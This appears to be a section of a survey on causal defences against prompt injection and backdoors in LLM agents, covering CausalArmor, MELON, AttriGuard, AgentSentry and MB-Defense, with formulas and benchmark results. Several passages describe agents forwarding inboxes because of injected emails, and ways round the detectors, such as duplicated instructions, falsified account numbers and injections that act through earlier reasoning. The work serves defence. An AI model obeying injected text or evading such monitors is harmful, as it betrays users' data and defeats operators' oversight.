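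### The chain of thought as mediator

In Causal Prompting, Zhang and colleagues use the model's chain of thought as the mediator between the prompt and the answer. They designed the method to reduce biases from training, not to stop attacks, but its causal assumptions would matter for both uses.

The model writes many reasoning chains for the same prompt, and an encoder groups them by similarity. Each group's share of the chains estimates the probability of its central chain. If 20 chains form groups of 12, 5 and 3, the weights are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. For each central chain, the method finds similar worked examples that contain both wrong and corrected reasoning. The model uses these examples to improve the chain and give an answer, and a weighted vote over the answers decides the result.

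For the front-door formula to apply, the biases must affect the chain of thought only through the prompt. Zhang and colleagues say they ignore any direct influence to simplify the graph. This assumption is hard to defend when one model writes both the reasoning and the answer, because the same bias in its weights can distort both. The formula also requires the chain to carry the prompt's entire effect on the answer, but the model can still read the question directly when it answers. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that answers do not always follow from the stated reasoning.

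If the model is backdoored, the vote could make the attack more likely to succeed. Suppose a trigger corrupts each chain independently with probability 0.8, and every corrupted chain leads to the attacker's answer. A simple majority vote over 20 chains would then choose that answer more than 99% of the time. Liu and colleagues' defence has the advantage here because a separate model writes the mediator, and the protected model need not see the original input.

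### Training against substitute triggers

Kim and Lee's own defence, MB-Defense, uses no causal graph. The defender can't set the attacker's trigger because it is unknown, so the defender creates substitutes. In the first stage, the defender adds a few triggers of its own to the training data, each paired with a meaningless string of words. This is meant to make the model represent these triggers and the attacker's in a similar way. In the second stage, the defender uses 128 clean examples to train the model to answer normally when a substitute is present, in the hope that the model will also stop responding to the attacker's trigger.

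Kim and Lee tested whether the triggers had merged by adding each kind to clean instructions in Llama-2-7B and measuring how the last internal state changed. On average, the main directions of change for one kind of trigger accounted for 25% of the squared change caused by the other when the attacker's target behaviour was rudeness, and 37% when it was refusal. Random directions accounted for at most about 0.1%. The representations therefore partly overlapped, but this measurement does not establish that the shared part causes the behaviour.

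The group tested four kinds of trigger with both behaviours in Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-8B. The defence reduced the attack success rate from 36–96% to at most 3.7%. In most cases, it also moderately reduced performance on ordinary instructions. For example, when the planted behaviour was rudeness, the share of ordinary instructions that Qwen3-8B answered properly fell from 78–85% to 77–81%, compared with 90% for a model trained on clean data.

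However, the number of substitutes made a large difference. The next table gives the attack success rate in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, again with rude answers as the planted behaviour.

| Substitute triggers | Rare word | Grammatical pattern | Inserted sentence | Paraphrase style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 78.9% | 81.7% | 97.2% | 38.5% |

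Kim and Lee suggest that six substitutes taught the model to give a special response to anything unusual, including the attacker's trigger. They could detect this failure because they had planted the backdoor themselves. A developer facing a real attacker could confirm that the model ignores the substitutes, but not that it ignores a trigger nobody has found. The experiments also tested only one attacker's trigger at a time, and none of the planted behaviours involved obeying an injected command.

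## Can a defender tell whether untrusted text caused an action?

A company that controls only the software around a model can use counterfactual replay, which means holding back each proposed tool call, running the model again on an altered copy of the conversation and checking whether it still proposes the call.

Suppose the email assistant proposes to forward the inbox. The company can rerun the assistant without the outsider's email to test whether the email was necessary for the action. It can also keep the email and remove the employee's request to test whether the email was sufficient, given the rest of the prompt. Neither test requires a list of suspicious phrases. The hard part is deciding what a changed or unchanged action means.

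### A score for each part of the prompt

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, use a score called leave-one-out attribution. If C is the full context, X one part of it and Y the proposed action, the score of X is

Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X).

Suppose the assistant forwards the inbox with probability 0.80. Without the employee's request, the probability is 0.70, and without the email it is 0.01. With natural logarithms, the scores are

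request: log(0.80 / 0.70) = 0.13

email: log(0.80 / 0.01) = 4.38.

The email has a higher score than the request, because removing the email makes the action 80 times less likely. In a harmless session, Kim and colleagues expect the request to have the higher score.

B(s) subtracts probabilities and removes only the injected command, whereas this score takes a ratio and removes a whole tool result. An email that raised the probability of an action from 0.0001 to 0.008 would also score 4.38, even though the action would still be unlikely. This matters little in practice because the software computes the score only after the agent has proposed the action.

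CausalArmor runs the test only before privileged actions, such as sending, writing or executing something. Many providers do not reveal the probabilities it needs, so a smaller open model, Gemma-3-12B, computes them instead. It scores the agent's proposed action once with the full context, once without the request and once without each tool result. For three tool results, that makes five versions, which the model processes in one batch. The software then flags a tool result if

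Δ(tool result) / n > Δ(request) / n − τ,

where n is the number of tokens in the action and τ is a safety margin. The default margin is zero, and in that case dividing by n changes nothing, since both sides shrink equally.

A separate language model rewrites each flagged tool result to remove instructions but keep facts. The software also replaces the agent's later reasoning with a placeholder, and the agent then chooses an action again.

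The scores describe the smaller model, not the agent. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier finding that leave-one-out scores correlate at 0.94 between models that differ tenfold in size. To test the substitution, they measured how many attacks the scoring models caught when Gemini 3 Pro was the agent. Models with more than 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, and those with more than 12 billion caught nearly all.

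They also derive a bound on the risk. If an agent takes T steps and could choose among m malicious actions, then

P(attack succeeds) ≤ T · m · exp(−(β + γ)).

Here β measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action once the flagged text is gone, and γ measures how strongly the rewritten text favours that action over a malicious one. With 10 steps and 5 malicious actions, the bound falls below 1% when β + γ exceeds 8.5. But the proof assumes that β and γ are positive at every step, which amounts to assuming that the software successfully found and cleaned the injection.

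### Masking the request or weakening the commands

MELON, a defence from 2025, runs the agent a second time with the same tool results but with the user's request masked. If the agent proposes the same tool call in both runs, MELON treats the call as an attack caused by the tool results. A call that the user asked for should not appear in the masked run.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the request and tries to keep the facts in the tool results, but weakens any commands in those results. A language model turns structured data that resembles a tool call into ordinary sentences. It also changes direct address into the third person, so that "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent." An optional third step weakens the reasons a text gives for an action.

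The agent then chooses again, with its earlier actions unchanged and the rewritten text in place of the original. The call goes ahead if the agent calls the same function with the same arguments in the second run. If only the arguments differ, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's request. Otherwise the software blocks the call and returns a warning to the agent.

In tests with GPT-4.1-mini, 12.2% of attacks succeeded when the rewriting only flattened structured data, and none succeeded when it also changed the grammatical person to remove direct address.

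When He and colleagues had the agent work directly from the rewritten text, it completed 61.8% of harmless tasks, compared with 70.6% when it used that text only for checking. Rewriting loses details that the agent needs for its tool calls.

### Changing both parts

AgentSentry combines these ideas in four runs, which pair the original or masked request with the original or cleaned tool output. In the masked runs, a fixed prompt replaces the request and instructs the model to quote any passage in the tool output meant to control it, and to name the action that passage calls for. The software removes only the quoted passages to produce the cleaned version.

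The decision depends mostly on two comparisons. The software checks whether the pending action disappears when it keeps the employee's request but cleans the tool output. It also checks whether the injected action disappears when it cleans the output in the same way under the substitute prompt. If both actions disappear, the software raises an alarm.

*AgentSentry* gives the example of a user who wants to schedule a lunch. A calendar entry contains an injected instruction to read the user's unread email and forward it.

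| Step | Pending action | Pending action after cleaning | Injected action after cleaning | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up a contact | Unchanged | Gone | No |
| 2 | Create the lunch event | Unchanged | Gone | No |
| 3 | Read unread email | Gone | Gone | Yes |

The injection was in the context throughout, but it affected the agent's choice only at the third step. A filter that reacted to the injection's presence would have intervened while the agent was still doing what the user wanted.

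After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned text. In a test on office tasks, agents under attack completed 92.3% of their users' tasks with this procedure, but 55.4% when the software stopped at the alarm.

Two further triggers can fire even when the pending action is legitimate, so an alarm from them does not establish that untrusted text caused that action. One responds to the tool output's growing influence over three successive steps, and the other to a pending action that matches an injected action from a recent step. In an example about hotels, an alarm came as the agent was about to look up London reviews, which it would also have done with cleaned text. Cleaning the text was still useful, because the injection was meant to add a hotel recommendation to the final answer.

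### How well the defences work

All four defences have results on AgentDojo. The table averages over several types of attack, and each cell gives the value without the defence and then with it. Running time is relative to an undefended agent.

| Defence and agent model | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.2% → 0.5% | 53.6% → 56.3% | 43.8% → 52.7% | 1.3× |
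| AgentSentry, Qwen3-Max | 33.2% → 0% | 85.6% → 80.4% | 57.7% → 82.5% | 2.2× |
| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% → 0% | 57.6% → 67.4% | 42.7% → 52.3% | 2.8× |
| MELON, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% → 0.3% | 57.6% → 54.4% | 42.7% → 34.7% | 1.4× |

The MELON figures come from He and colleagues. The running times for CausalArmor and AgentSentry are for harmless tasks, and the other two running times are for attacked tasks. Kim and colleagues measured a longer running time for MELON, about 2.2 times normal on harmless tasks. Each test used fewer than 100 harmless tasks, so chance could explain the apparent improvements when there was no attack.

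A model that already resists injections gains less from a defence like CausalArmor. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded between 5.1% and 8.9% of the time without CausalArmor and at most 0.1% of the time with it. However, the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks with the defence, 86.6% compared with 92.8%. Where attacks are rare, that loss could outweigh the benefit.

The results also depend on who runs the test. *AgentSentry* reports average attack success rates of 12% to 13% for CausalArmor on three agent models. The defence intervened in 45% to 66% of harmless tasks. For AttriGuard, the attack success rates were 1.5% to 7.3%, with interventions in 21% to 26% of harmless tasks. These results are much worse than those the two defences' developers published.

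Several differences could account for the gap. The agent models and some of the attacks were different, and the newer release of AgentDojo had 949 attack cases, compared with 629 in the release CausalArmor used. He and colleagues had also excluded 62 of 944 cases that they considered outside their defence's scope. The group that ran the new tests was promoting a rival method, and others have not yet tested that method's result of zero successful attacks in a similar way. Even taken at face value, zero successes in 949 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.39%.

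### Attackers who adapt

In the harshest test, by He and colleagues, a program that knew how each defence worked rewrote its attack up to 200 times in each of 61 cases, using information about which calls the defence had blocked. With Gemini as the agent, the attack succeeded in 4 cases (6.6%) against AttriGuard and 50 (82.0%) against MELON. Allowing 500 attempts raised the success rate against MELON to 90.2% but didn't change the rate against AttriGuard. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, the success rate against AttriGuard was 9.8%.

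One possible explanation is that MELON's rule catches an injection that produces the same action with or without the user's request. If an injected action depends on the request, it disappears from the masked run just as a legitimate action would.

Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on DoomArena, a benchmark in which an attacking language model reads the conversation and alters a shop's product database in response. On Gemini 3 Pro, CausalArmor lowered the attack success rate from 88.9% to 3.7%. An attacker that adapts to the conversation is easier to withstand than one that optimises text against the attribution score.

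AgentSentry tests its defence against attacks altered in 36 ways to target parts of it. Only 19 of these worked on an undefended agent, and the defence stopped 17 of those 19. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of working attacks that get past the defence runs from 1% to 33%. The alterations were also fixed, so the test gives little evidence of how well the defence would stop an attacker who keeps searching for one that works.

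### Two copies of the same injection

Leave-one-out attribution can miss the causes of an effect when more than one of them is sufficient. Suppose two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Removing just one fire would not have saved the house, so a test that removes one fire at a time finds no cause.

An attacker could create the same situation by repeating an instruction in two emails. Suppose the assistant forwards the inbox with probability 0.80 when it has read both emails, 0.79 when it has read either one and 0.01 when it has read neither. Each email scores log(0.80 / 0.79) = 0.01. If the employee's request scores 0.13 as before, CausalArmor flags neither email at its default margin. Removing both emails together would give a score of 4.38.

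A larger margin doesn't solve the problem. For a 20-token action, the software would flag the two emails once τ exceeded 0.0060, but at 0.0067 it would also flag every document that has no influence on the action.

Kim and colleagues discuss attackers who split an instruction across several documents. In their tests, one passage usually still triggered the action, which they call a causal bottleneck. If the assistant needs both halves of an instruction, removing either half stops the action, so the leave-one-out test works well and gives each half a high score. The test fails when there are several copies of an instruction and each is enough to trigger the action, because no single copy is then a bottleneck.

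They suggest testing groups of passages in future work, for example with Shapley values, which average a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. For the two emails, the calculation is

½ [log(0.79 / 0.01) + log(0.80 / 0.79)] = ½ (4.37 + 0.01) = 2.19.

Each email now gets half of the joint effect, far above the request's score. But an exact calculation for 10 tool results requires 1,024 versions of the context, compared with 12 for leave-one-out, so a working system would need an approximation.

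The other defences are less vulnerable to copied instructions. AttriGuard weakens all earlier tool results at once, and MELON leaves both copies in place while it removes the user's request. AgentSentry cuts every controlling passage it finds in the tool output it is examining, but a copy elsewhere in the agent's history would remain.

### Actions that should depend on a document

Suppose an employee asks an assistant with access to the company's bank account to pay an attached bill. The assistant proposes the right payment with probability 0.90. Without the request, the probability is 0.05. Without the bill, it is 0.001, because the assistant cannot know the amount or the account number. The request scores log(0.90 / 0.05) = 2.89 and the bill scores log(0.90 / 0.001) = 6.80, so the bill's score is much higher even though the payment is legitimate.

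High influence is therefore weak evidence of an attack when a document supplies the details. This may partly explain why CausalArmor intervened in so many harmless tasks in the *AgentSentry* tests. An intervention need not cause harm, since the rewriting model should remove instructions and leave the amount unchanged, but it takes time and the rewriting can go wrong.

AttriGuard and AgentSentry address the problem more directly by trying to separate commands from facts. AttriGuard's rewriting leaves the amount in the bill, so the agent should still make the payment in the second run. AgentSentry's substitute prompt states that ordinary procedures and factual claims are not attempts at control. MELON would also allow the payment, because the agent has no reason to pay anything once the user's request is removed.

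As with edits to internal states, the same leniency helps an attacker who changes a fact, such as the account number on the bill. Both attacks that got past AgentSentry in the adaptive test put a false recipient in what looked like ordinary data. *AgentSentry* acknowledges that replay cannot determine whether a plausible value is true.

### Unusual prompts

Every rerun uses an altered prompt, and the alteration itself can change the agent's behavior. If the software deletes a tool result, the conversation may contain a function call with no reply, and the agent might then repeat the call or ask for help. This makes the proposed action less likely, so the deleted text gets a high score even if its content had little influence.

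Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their test, which removes passages, relies on an "operational" notion of causation and is not a full structural causal model. They leave meaning-preserving interventions to future work. AttriGuard's rewriting comes closer to such an intervention because it keeps the form of the conversation.

AgentSentry's masked runs have a similar problem because they remove the employee's request and also add a prompt about attempts at control, so a change in the action could come from either. The comparison that keeps the request in both runs avoids this because only the tool output differs. However, it still depends on the substitute prompt to find the passages that need cutting. With a smaller change to the request in place of the substitute prompt, about 20% of attacks succeeded, close to the 22.5% that succeeded with cleaning disabled.

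Chance can also change an action between runs, so AttriGuard tolerates small differences in arguments. When He and colleagues required an exact match instead, the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 70.6% to 64.7%.

### Influence from an earlier step

The test can miss an injection that has already influenced the assistant's reasoning. Suppose the assistant reads the outsider's email, writes in its reasoning that it must forward the inbox to unlock a document, and two steps later proposes to forward it. If the software removes the email but leaves the reasoning, the probability of forwarding might fall only from 0.80 to 0.75. The email's score would be 0.06, less than the request's 0.13, even though the email started the sequence.

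The agent's earlier reasoning is a mediator between the email and the action, so removing the email while keeping the reasoning measures only the email's direct effect. Measuring the total effect would require rerunning the agent from before it read the email, but the two runs could then diverge for harmless reasons. He et al. kept the agent's earlier actions fixed to prevent this, but doing so may also preserve reasoning that an injection has already influenced.

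CausalArmor hides the agent's earlier reasoning, but only after it has flagged a tool result. Hiding the reasoning helps the agent recover, and without this step the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%. The step does not help when an injection's influence has moved entirely into the reasoning, because CausalArmor would never flag the source.

AgentSentry's memory of recent steps is meant to detect delayed effects. The researchers tested it on 96 longer attacks, in which the injection took effect late, passed through stored memory or built up from several sources. Eleven succeeded against AgentSentry, 37 against CausalArmor and 71 against AttriGuard. In half of the 96 cases, no single step looked wrong, because the agent sent an authorised message to the right person but included material it should not have collected. Of these 48 attacks, 7 succeeded when AgentSentry used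 its trigger that tracks growing influence, and 43 succeeded without it.

Other defences keep a graph of the whole session. *ARGUS* (2026) adds a node for each new piece of text and links it to whatever brought it into the agent's view. Before any action that changes something, the software traces the links backward to look for a harmless justification. *AgentTracer* (2026) can extend its graph across sessions by searching old logs for the tool call that stored a suspicious memory. It found the point of injection in more than 85% of 45 such cases. It relies on the agent's written reasoning, so tracing works less well if the agent doesn't record any.

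A link in such a graph is a claim that one thing influenced another, and it may be wrong. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) points out that if a language model builds the graph after reading injected text, the text can manipulate the graph too. Replay has an advantage because it tests a link by changing its source. A graph could help by suggesting which earlier source to change.

### Causing an action and authorising it

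Even a perfect causal test would leave open whether the untrusted text was allowed to have its effect. The two questions can have any combination of answers:

| Action | Did outside text cause it? | Was it authorised? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant forwards the inbox because an email says to | Yes | No |
| The assistant pays the amount on a bill at the employee's request | Yes, in part | Yes |
| The assistant forwards the inbox because the employee insists, against the system prompt | No | No |
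| The assistant answers in Spanish because the employee asks | No | Yes |

The third case is a direct injection, and these defences would let it pass. They treat the user's request as the standard of legitimate influence, so an action that depends on it looks legitimate. CausalArmor does not score the system prompt, though such a score could be informative. If forwarding has probability 0.10 with the system prompt and 0.60 without it, the score is log(0.10 / 0.60) = −1.79, which indicates that the operator's rule makes the action less likely. But if the model ignored the rule completely, the score would be zero, so it would not detect the most thorough bypass.

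Delegation, which also let attacks past CounterSteer, causes the opposite difficulty. The defence by He et al. does not aim to cover full delegation, such as a request to complete the to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit. It does aim to cover partial delegation, such as a request to read a web page and email Alice if the page is in English and Bob otherwise. The page's content may determine which of the two receives the email, but it should not cause the email to be sent to Carol.

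This example suggests that the software should block any action outside A(s, r), the set of actions that the system prompt s and the request r permit regardless of what the outside text contains. Here, the set includes emails to Alice and Bob but not to Carol. If the software could always work out the set, it would not need to know what caused an action, because an unauthorised email to Carol is wrong whether an injection or an ordinary mistake produced it.

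Real requests seldom specify so clearly which actions are allowed, so a causal test is useful. An agent that opens a web page the user didn't mention may be showing sensible initiative or following an injection. If it opens the page only when a document commands it to, an injection becomes the more likely explanation. All the attacks that succeeded against AttriGuard in the adaptive test exploited this uncertainty. They were meant to make the agent visit a particular website, and a mild hint that more information was available there was enough. He et al. argue that the attribution was not mistaken, since the visit could plausibly serve the user's task, but the user never chose that website.

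Some defences add explicit rules about what can authorise an action. *ARGUS* extracts the fixed parts of the user's task at the start, so that later text can fill in missing details but not change the task. After an alarm, AgentSentry allows an action only if the policy permits the function and each sensitive argument is supported by the request, the software's trusted state or the cleaned text. The cleaned text is the weakest of these sources because a false account number can remain in it.

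*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* separates the two questions by building two graphs and comparing them. One records how the agent arrived at its actions and where their arguments came from. The other records what the user authorised, and the software builds it in a context that outside text cannot reach. For the bill, the authorised graph could let the document supply the amount but require the account number to come from the company's own records. For the to-do list, a graph built without reading the file cannot list the permitted tasks, so someone would still have to decide how much authority to give the file.
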